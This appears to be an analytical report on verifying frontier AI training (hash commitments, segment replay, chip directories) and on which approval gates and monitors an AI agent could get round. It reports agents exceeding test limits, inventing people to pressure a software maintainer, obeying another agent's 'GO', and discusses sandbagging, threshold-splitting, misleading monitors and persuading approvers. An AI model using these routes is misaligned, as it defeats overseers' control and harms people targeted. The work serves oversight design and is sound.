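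A run could be checked through workload attestation, in which a chip signs a certificate stating that a particular program turned particular inputs into particular results, each identified by its hash. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, reports that Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of the confidential computing this relies on. Certificates would be exact and take few resources to produce, but they are only as trustworthy as the chip, which the inspected company keeps in its own building. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology of this kind. A verifier that doesn't trust the developer's chips can repeat some of the training on its own chips.

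### Repeating a sample of the training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a way to do this. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the run's settings, its data in the order the model saw them, and regular checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats only short segments. With details from later versions, the procedure runs as follows:

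1. Before the run, the developer commits to its plan by giving the verifier hashes of the code, settings, data and starting weights. The manifest already contains most of these.
2. During the run, the developer saves a checkpoint at the end of every segment and commits to it with another hash.
3. At random moments, firmware on the chips copies the weights in their memory and records a hash. The transcript then has to match what the chips really held.
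4. After the developer has committed to the checkpoints, a random draw selects the segments to check.
5. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each selected segment, repeats the training steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The random draw of segments to check has to come after the developer's commitment, because a developer that knew the selection beforehand could falsify the other segments. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) takes its random numbers from something that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the next block of a public blockchain.

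The developer can commit to thousands of checkpoints with a single hash by using a Merkle tree, which hashes each checkpoint and then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. With 10,000 segments, the developer can later prove that a selected segment was in the original record by revealing 14 further hashes, without disclosing the other segments.

*OVIG* (2026) applies a similar procedure to training that one company does for another. A committee repeats the selected parts, and the company that did the training gets paid only if all of them pass.

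### How many segments to check

If a share s of the segments is false, k random checks find at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For example, if 1% of the segments are false and the verifier checks 300, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In a run of 10,000 segments, rerunning 300 takes 3% of the training compute.

For a frontier run, 3% is a lot of compute. The pretraining run in the earlier example used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 35 days, so each segment would last about five minutes. The 300 checks would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the entire example reinforcement learning run.

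Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for checking, because the number of checks depends on the share of segments that are false and hardly at all on the total number of segments. With 100,000 segments of 30 seconds, 300 checks would repeat only 0.3% of the run. But the developer would have to save a checkpoint every 30 seconds, and at 2 terabytes each the weights alone would fill 200 petabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this storage by having the verifier draw segments after each pass through the training data, so the developer can delete the data saved for the others. In their tests this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

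The 95% figure depends on several assumptions:

- The developer can't predict or influence the draw.
- Repeating a false segment always exposes it. If it does so only 80% of the time, the chance of detection falls to 91%.
- At least 1% of the segments are false. In the pretraining example, 1% is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a good deal of unapproved training could fit into less.
- The transcript covers the whole run, from the approved starting weights to the ones the developer now uses.

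The verifier needs many more checks to find smaller changes. For a similar problem, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). For a run with 10,000 segments, 3,200 checks would mean repeating 32% of the run. If only one of those segments is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it.

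A single false segment can matter a great deal, since a transcript that joined parts of two different runs might be wrong only at the join. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, and more demanding ones on a sample. In one of the lighter tests, the verifier can compare hashes to confirm that each segment starts with exactly the weights the previous one ended with.

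### Why honest runs don't repeat exactly

A verifier that repeats an honestly reported training segment will usually get slightly different weights. Computers round each result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Thousands of chips working together don't always add their results in the same order, and the small differences grow as training continues.

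The verifier therefore accepts a segment if the distance between its own weights W′ and the recorded weights W is below a tolerance ε, or ‖W′ − W‖ < ε. Segments have to be short so that the differences don't grow too large. Nguyen and colleagues set ε by repeating parts of one of their own runs, where they know nobody cheated, and measure each difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

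Real changes can pass as rounding error if ε is too large, but lowering it makes honest developers more likely to fail. If an honest segment fails 0.1% of the time, an honest developer has a 26% chance of at least one failure over 300 checks. The verifier would therefore need a second test before accusing anyone or stopping a run.

The verifier also needs a computing cluster similar to the developer's, because different chips, or a different number of them, may round results differently. Shavit expects such clusters to be hard to maintain.

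Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the manifest can't include hashes of data that the model writes during the run. The verifier would also have to repeat a sample of the model's attempts, using the recorded weights and random numbers, and check the graders' scores. If the model used tools, the transcript would have to include their responses too. Generating the attempts looks easier to reproduce exactly than the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems already produce identical outputs when they run a finished model with the same hardware, software and grouping of requests. They add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published software that keeps outputs identical even when the grouping changes, apparently with little loss of speed.

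### False transcripts that pass the test

Repeating a segment of training shows that the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next. It doesn't prove that the developer took those steps in the original run. Baker and colleagues call the first property faithfulness and the second uniqueness, and uniqueness is much harder to establish.

The method comes from proof-of-learning, a way for the owner of a model to prove that they trained it. Researchers later found that false records could pass the original test. Shavit points out that an approval gate has to resist a stronger opponent. The developer knows the true transcript and might be willing to spend more than the cost of the original run on a false one to hide a breach of the rules.

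Several further requirements make false transcripts harder to produce. The developer can generate the starting weights from a short random number that the verifier can check, and put the training data in a random order that it didn't choose. Models tend to remember the data they saw most recently, so the verifier can test whether each checkpoint remembers the data it supposedly saw last. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Baker and colleagues find these defences powerful but note that researchers have done only limited testing of them, and a random data order isn't possible when the model generates its data as it trains. Nobody has proved that a false transcript must take more resources to produce than it is worth, and Ansari rates cryptographic proof of training as one of the least mature mechanisms.

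### Keeping the developer's secrets

The verifier doesn't need to see the transcript. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the transcript there, software checks the transcript against the earlier hashes and repeats the selected segments, and the verifier learns only whether each segment passed. For 300 checks, that is at most 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes, while the weights in the example fill 2 terabytes.

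Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and operate the equipment, so that it can trust the results, while the developer guards the room and checks what leaves. The same cluster could run capability tests on the final weights or search the training data for forbidden material.

A pass-or-fail result is enough as long as every segment passes. When one fails, the verifier will want to know why, and each further answer reveals more information. The two sides could agree beforehand on a limit to how much extra information is revealed. Baker and colleagues also consider using AI agents as auditors, because an agent's memory can be wiped after the inspection, but they think it is unclear when agents will be reliable enough.

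Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, using the confidential computing in existing hardware. The pilot only covered testing models, which is easier than proving how they were trained.

### Tests on small models

Nguyen and colleagues implemented the commit, draw and repeat procedure and tested it on three kinds of small neural network, with 2,700 runs that included tampered training steps, mislabelled data and invented records. The procedure's F1 score, which combines the share of cheats caught with the share of flagged runs that were cheats, was between 0.91 and 0.98 out of 1. It wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs.

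They also tried to detect cheating from statistics about the training, without repeating any of it. This caught strong tampering but missed invented records that reused genuine statistics, which were caught only by repeating segments of the training. Spot-checking each submission took less than 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as one training run, mainly because the verifier trained a complete model of its own for the statistical comparison. No verifier could afford to do that for a frontier run, so it would have to rely on the spot checks.

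The largest of these models had 500,000 parameters, and the trillion-parameter example is two million times larger. The results support the sampling formula but provide little evidence about rounding differences across 100,000 chips.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) is a proof of concept for the record-keeping. It signs and hashes the materials and results of a training job as the job runs, so that others can detect later changes. It handles fairly simple models that classify or predict from tables and images. Shavit's full system, with snapshots on the chips and a trusted cluster, is a design.

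### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Probably new chips, because skilled attackers may defeat the security of current ones | The developer has physical control of the chips |
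| Network taps | Copies of some of the data passing between chips | Devices on existing clusters, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips | Nobody yet knows how to reconstruct a whole job from the data |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements, combined with repeated segments | Sensors on existing clusters and a trusted cluster | Imprecise measurements |
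| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report violations | Legal protection and private contact with the verifier | Depends on employees' willingness to speak |
| Staff interviews | Answers to an agreed set of questions | Access to employees | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Existing intelligence agencies | Others can't easily check the findings |

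Inspections support several layers. Inspectors can look for signs of tampering on chips and sensors, or confirm that chips are where their owner says. Baker and colleagues treat searches for hidden data centres as only a supplement, because a determined owner could hide one well.

A network tap on one server might receive 100 gigabytes of data a second, enough to fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it can keep only a sample. To reduce this problem, Cankaya and colleagues propose a device at the edge of the data centre that sends the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The developer stores the traffic and must produce any part the verifier requests. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor the other supplied. The device has only been simulated in software, where it handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical data centre link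 carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team. The design is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, so it would not directly reveal an unapproved model that the developer trained and used inside it.

Power data can show whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did, but only if the verifier has a good estimate of how efficiently those jobs should have run. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the example cluster, but power records show that the chips were busy for the full 35 days, long enough for 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% of their maximum speed. The 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP difference could be an undeclared run more than five times the size of the example reinforcement learning run, or the chips could have worked at only 33% of their maximum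 speed.

Researchers have begun to collect the measurements needed for such checks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) refers to recordings of the electric current in Nvidia H200 chips, including some made while training was hidden inside work declared as serving customers. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) addresses the related problem of recognising jobs from physical signals. As of April 2026, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power data.

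The three layers that depend on people need the least new technology. They work best when a violation would involve many employees. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. These layers would become less effective if AI systems took over most of the research, because fewer people would know what a run was for. Baker and colleagues expect people to remain in some roles, such as building and maintaining data centres. These employees could report an undeclared building full of chips but might not notice that a declared run was using the wrong data.

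### Chips that nobody declared

A verifier can test a false statement about a declared run because it has a transcript to compare with the hashes and a checkpoint to start from. It has neither for chips that the developer left out of its declaration. Those chips also cannot appear in a random sample, so s in the sampling formula is zero, and so is the chance of detection, however many checks the verifier makes. A company could therefore pass every test on its approved runs while training another model on undeclared chips.

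Undeclared work is easier to detect on a known cluster, where power data or network taps may reveal it. To rule out hidden clusters, the verifier needs a complete list of chips. Shavit proposes a directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its final owner, which is feasible while only a few factories can make advanced chips. Inspectors would then select chips from the directory, confirm that the owner still has them, and read the hashes of model weights that the chips recorded.

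Inspectors can catch large runs by checking only a few chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and each records its weights every ten days on average. Shavit calculates that inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching, within a month, a run that reached twice a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a run uses so many of the company's chips that even a small sample is very likely to include one. With a limit of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute used for GPT-3, inspectors would have to examine 24,300 chips a year.

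Shavit also estimated that a global inspectorate would need roughly 232 inspectors, assuming a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP and ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is fewer than the 280 or so that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

All these figures assume the directory is complete. Chips sold before it existed might never appear in it, and even recent sales records can be wrong, as the Megaspeed case suggests. Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate models, and Shavit would exempt some chips from recording weights until there is a reliable way to recognise large training runs. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that owners let the verifier monitor.

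Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to workloads on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. The example reinforcement learning run, at 2.5 million chip-hours, is equivalent to about 1,700 chips running for two months, near the bottom of that range. Smaller runs could be indistinguishable from measurement error.

A developer that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false transcript but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the developer will hide the cluster, and the chance of detection will be about 30%. Repeating more segments of the declared run wouldn't raise that chance. The verifier would do better to spend the money on tracing chips and on giving employees a safe way to report what they know.

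## Which controls a capable agent could get round

A developer that wants to cheat can buy chips, hire engineers and hide a building. An AI agent working on the developer's cluster is fast, can run many copies of itself at once, and already has the permissions its work requires. But it can't physically open a server or press the button on an approver's signing device. The agent could get round some controls by finding a single software flaw, but for others it would also need people's help.

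Most controls leave a record when they fail, but the record helps only if somebody reads it. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test in January. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained this case, so the evidence went unnoticed in the company's files for about seven months.

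The table lists the controls roughly by how much outside help an agent would need, starting with the least.

| Control | What it stops | What defeating it would require | Would it leave a trace? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained disposition to ask first | Attempts at unapproved steps | A hard task or a misleading setting | Yes, in transcripts | Strong: repeated lapses in 2026 |
| Sandbox and network isolation | Agents reaching outside systems | An unknown software flaw or a configuration error | Usually, in network records | Strong: real failures at OpenAI and Anthropic |
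| Monitoring | Misconduct that people can still interrupt | Reasoning that misleads the monitor, or credentials for the logs | Yes, if nobody can rewrite the logs | Mixed: one live alert within 15 minutes, one miss on a past incident |
| Central stop service | Further output from the model | Administrator credentials, or a job outside the service | Yes, if a separate system counts requests | The developer's own account |
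| Signed permission at the scheduler | Jobs that differ from the approved one | Several people's keys, credentials for the checking program, or machines it doesn't cover | Yes, if the records sit outside the cluster | Sound cryptography, but no published test of a full system |
| Two-person release of weights | Copying by a single account | Two people's credentials, or a flaw in the software that uses the weights | Yes, in access logs | Thin: no outside rating of a named laboratory appears to exist |
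| Upload limit | Fast theft of weights | A long, slow transfer, strong compression or physical access | Yes, in traffic counts | Calculations and tests on small models |
| Human approvers | Runs whose flaws they recognise | Misleading evidence or persuasion | Hardly: a misled approver's signature looks like any other | Large experiments on the public, none on approvers |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Large rentals under a false name | False papers, a human accomplice, or orders split among providers | Yes, but scattered across companies | Ansari rates them as near-term |
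| Repeating samples of a run | False records of a declared run | A convincing false transcript, or undeclared chips | A false transcript does, undeclared chips may not | Tests on very small models |
| Chip licences | Chips running without permission | The authority's signing keys, or physical work on every chip with resources close to a state's | Yes, if inspectors visit | Designs without a working prototype |

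An agent on the cluster could meet the requirements in the first few rows by itself, but those in the last few involve identity papers, buildings or hardware. Ansari's threat analysis covers commercial actors, well-resourced groups and states. An agent acting alone would be less able than any of these to attack a chip. With a human accomplice, it could do whatever that person can do, so its ability to deceive and persuade people matters as much as its skill with software.

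### What agents did in tests in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well frontier models can hack simulated networks called cyber ranges. The agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it alone over many steps. On one range, agents succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and 6 of 10 in May.

With samples this small, the rise from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten could be due to chance. If the nine successes were split at random between the two sets of attempts, the second set would get six or more about 18% of the time. Success on a simulated network also doesn't prove that an agent could defeat a well-defended laboratory. The results do show that long attacks without human help are no longer rare in testing.

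AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) has stronger evidence because the agents acted on the real internet. AISI tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits that targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

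Several safeguards were off or missing:

- AISI had deliberately left the agents' internet access on.
- It had switched off the classifiers that the developers use to block dangerous cyber activity.
- It had no monitor built to watch the tests as they ran.
- It had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The incident shows what agents may do with a permission given for another purpose. It is not evidence against sandboxes, because the agents did not break out of theirs or try to.

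Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are unreliable measures of how the models generally behave, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity.

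Detection was much slower than the response. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

AISI had also misconfigured some of the tasks, so the agents wrongly concluded that those tasks had no permitted solution. This explains part of the behaviour, but agents also went too far in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

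The invented identities are the most worrying detail for approval gates, because an agent could try the same approach on a cloud provider's customer checks or on an engineer who can grant an exception. It failed here because the maintainer was careful, as was a member of the public who opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agents were trying to finish a task, not to obtain more training or avoid an approval, so the incident is good evidence of what agents can do but much weaker evidence that they would try to get round an approval gate.

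### Persuading the approvers

An agent that can't forge a signature might persuade the people who hold the keys to sign. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information, and measured each effect against a conversation about a neutral subject.

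| Persuader | Average shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| AI systems | About 13 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Coaching with the AI system that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the neutral conversation, an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

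The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

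Hackenburg and colleagues mention human auditors as possible targets of a misaligned AI but did not test any. Approvers know the subject, expect to hear a one-sided case and can consult each other. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the topic, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The 13 points do not measure how far a safety reviewer would change their mind.

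Even so, a safety case drafted by an agent would present many claims quickly, which is what worked best in these experiments. If an approver needs ten minutes to check a claim, 37 claims take more than six hours and 12 take two. An approval procedure could therefore limit the length of the case, require evidence for every claim, and ban private conversations between approvers and the agents involved in a run. These limits would probably make the agent about as persuasive as a very good human advocate, who can still mislead people, so approvers would still need the dissenting report and direct access to the evidence.

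A second vote after a delay might also help. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They did not measure how much it drops within a few days, which is as long as a developer is likely to wait.

### Leaving the gate intact and making it irrelevant

An agent can defeat the purpose of a gate without tampering with it. Even if the signatures are genuine and the scheduler works, capability can grow somewhere the gate does not apply, or the approvers can make their decision based on false information.

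The simplest way to get round the controls is to keep each project below the compute threshold. In five weeks, ten projects working on the same model, each with the earlier quota of 50,000 chip-hours a week, would use as much compute as the example reinforcement learning run. Agents managing those projects could combine the results without disguising any individual job. More efficient algorithms would shorten the time. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain rely on compute figures reported by developers. None has an independent technical way to check those figures, or to find out whether someone has avoided a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or training spread across several sites. Capability tests at fixed intervals would detect growth that compute thresholds miss.

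A capability test depends on the model trying its best. A model that deliberately does badly, which researchers often call sandbagging, can stay below the score that triggers a new approval. Suppose a run needs fresh approval when the model solves 60% of a set of tasks. A model that can solve 75% would score about 56% if it deliberately failed a quarter of the tasks it can solve, and that looks like an ordinary result. Failure on a difficult task is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do it, though success does prove that it can.

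Testers have some ways to detect a model that deliberately scores below its ability. If three checkpoints score 42%, 50% and 58% and the next scores 45%, the drop needs an explanation before anyone approves more training. Testers can also train a copy of the model briefly on solved examples, and a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. Neither check is conclusive, because scores also vary for other reasons and a careful model could keep its results on a smooth curve.

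There is little evidence that models would do this to avoid a gate. In the 2026 incidents, agents mostly erred in the opposite direction, breaking rules to complete a task or earn a higher score. But some of Anthropic's findings suggest that behaviour can depend on who seems to be watching. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about one of its intrusions, it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer. This is one reason for OpenAI's advice, in The Indian Express, to track whether models recognise tests. An approver could refuse to count results from any test the model recognised.

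Tests also fail without any deception. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Those checks would have misled an approver who relied on them as badly as deliberate underperformance would, and such gaps in testing are much better documented than deliberate underperformance.

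The third way an agent could get round a gate is by helping to run it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all initial security alerts before people see them, and check changes to code. People remain responsible for high-impact decisions. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". An agent that sorts the alerts could dismiss the important one without having to break into anything.

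Developers can't simply remove agents from this work. After the January incident came to light, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Reading them at one minute each would take one person about 4,000 working years. A first scan selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Agents also help find weaknesses before an attacker does, and OpenAI now runs its break-out tests continuously.

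People can keep control of the program that checks permissions because it is small. If it has 5,000 lines of code and a careful reviewer reads 200 an hour, two people can each read all of it in 25 hours. Agents could still search it for flaws and propose repairs, as long as no change takes effect until people have read and signed it. The same rule should cover the settings that determine which alerts reach a person.

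### Layers that fail together

Since no single control is reliable, developers combine several. Suppose an unapproved step has to get past a sandbox, a monitor and a permission check, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts.

Now suppose the three layers share a weakness that arises once in 1,000 attempts and disables them all. The risk becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 0.001001, which is roughly 1,000 times higher than before. Almost all of it comes from the shared weakness. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the risk only to about 0.00100001, but halving the frequency of the weakness would nearly halve the risk.

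Engineers call it common-cause failure when a single cause defeats several layers of protection. Assuming a rate of one in 1,000 is not pessimistic. If each layer fails one time in 100, that rate means only a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that also affects the others.

Agents also make many attempts. Across 10,000 attempts, an independent one-in-a-million risk per attempt adds up to about a 1% chance of at least one failure. If a shared weakness arises at random once in 1,000 attempts, at least one complete failure is almost certain. A permanent flaw, by contrast, is open to every attempt until someone repairs it. Because one repair protects against all later attempts, it is worth searching for such flaws before a run starts.

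In each of the 2026 incidents, the testers removed several layers of protection at once because they wanted to measure a model's full hacking ability. AISI allowed internet access and disabled the classifiers. Anthropic ran its models without the cyber safeguards of its released products, in an environment that was supposed to be offline but was not. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not use its usual instructions to the model, its safety classifiers, its automatic review of actions or its monitoring of the model's reasoning. A risk estimate that assumed all the normal layers were in place would have been wrong for these tests, in which agents had the most reason to attack something.

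Anthropic also found a shared weakness when it ran newer monitors on the records of its incidents. Monitors that examine activity afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as causing no real harm. The model's disposition and the monitor therefore failed for the same reason. New monitors that block actions live caught such behaviour reliably, and the classifiers of a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have stopped the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Not all of the layers shared the weakness, then, though this result comes from Anthropic's own tests on known cases.

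A developer can look for common causes of failure by asking, for each pair of controls, what single event would disable both. The cause might be a stolen administrator account, a faulty software package, a model that writes and reviews the code, or an executive's order. Two monitors built on the same model share many such causes, even if one reads reasoning and the other reads network records, while a chip licence from an outside authority shares few with a sandbox the developer runs.

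### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no control of this kind can work in principle on a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any person. A journal published the paper in 2021. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no program can answer it correctly for every program and input. The argument then runs as follows:

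1. Suppose there is a program called Harm that always gives an answer and correctly predicts whether any program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Running T on I in isolation harms nobody.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful.
4. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs forever.
5. Asking Harm about the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops, for every T and I. Turing proved this impossible, so Harm can't exist.

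Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so predicting its effects would be at least as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do. The proof seems correct, but the conclusion depends on what they mean by containment. They call a machine containable if some strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise, without ever making a mistake.

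The proof rules out a perfect answer for every program, but it still allows correct answers about some programs. An approval gate needs only those, because approvers can refuse any run they can't verify. Suppose they allow only runs that they can show within a month to be safe. They will refuse many harmless runs, but if their method of verification is sound, they will never approve a harmful one.

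Melo, Máximo and colleagues make a similar reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that developers could build models from a limited set of operations that they have proved safe. They also want a guarantee that the model always stops after a finite number of steps. A compute budget gives a similar guarantee for a training run. We know that a run capped at 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations will stop, but predicting its effects could still take more computation than anyone has.

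Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that formal methods can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but think a superintelligence limited in this way would be useless for problems like epidemics or climate change. They have a point about the loss of usefulness. Approvers who required proof would refuse every frontier run, so in practice they will accept weaker evidence and sometimes approve a harmful run.

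The reply is also limited because, in the paper's control procedure, a harmful program stops as soon as the procedure disables it. A real refusal takes effect only if the scheduler, the chips and the people who run them carry it out, possibly while an agent works against them. Mathematics does not settle whether they can, because that depends on the weaknesses listed in the table. Refusing the next training run also does not contain a superintelligence that is already running. The reply therefore works best for a gate that closes early, while the existing model is still too weak to defeat it.

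### Whether external control makes alignment unnecessary

OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure dropped more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is good evidence that developers still need to worry about a model's disposition, even if an external control works regardless of it.

A reduction of that size means far fewer attempts get past the external controls. Suppose 10,000 sessions produce 1,000 attempts to break a rule, and the controls stop 99% of them, so ten succeed. With 100 times fewer attempts, the same controls would let through an average of 0.1. Without any change in the model's behaviour, the controls would have to stop 99.99% of attempts to get the same result.

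OpenAI ran this test itself, on one kind of task, and "more than 100-fold" is what this setup can achieve, which may not be typical. The result also reflects the instructions and software around the model, which a developer can remove, so it doesn't isolate the effect of alignment training. It shows that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its setting. That helps when the developer controls the setting, but another agent might change it.

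Training seems to help too, though less. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the task had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is uncertain what they would do in a real one. A 30% rate is far too high for a developer to rely on a model's disposition alone, but the drop from 80% leaves the sandbox and the monitor with fewer attempts to stop.

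A good disposition can also limit the damage after external controls have failed. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to take part. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. This may have been luck, because the model usually continued when researchers replayed the situation. Claude Opus 4.7 responded more reliably to signs about permission. It had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, but it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

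A model's willingness to wait for permission isn't enough if it accepts permission from anyone. One of the agents in the Hugging Face incident hesitated before running code on the company's systems because it recognised this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. They can do this only if they can reliably recognise authorised instructions, for example by a signature that no other agent can produce.
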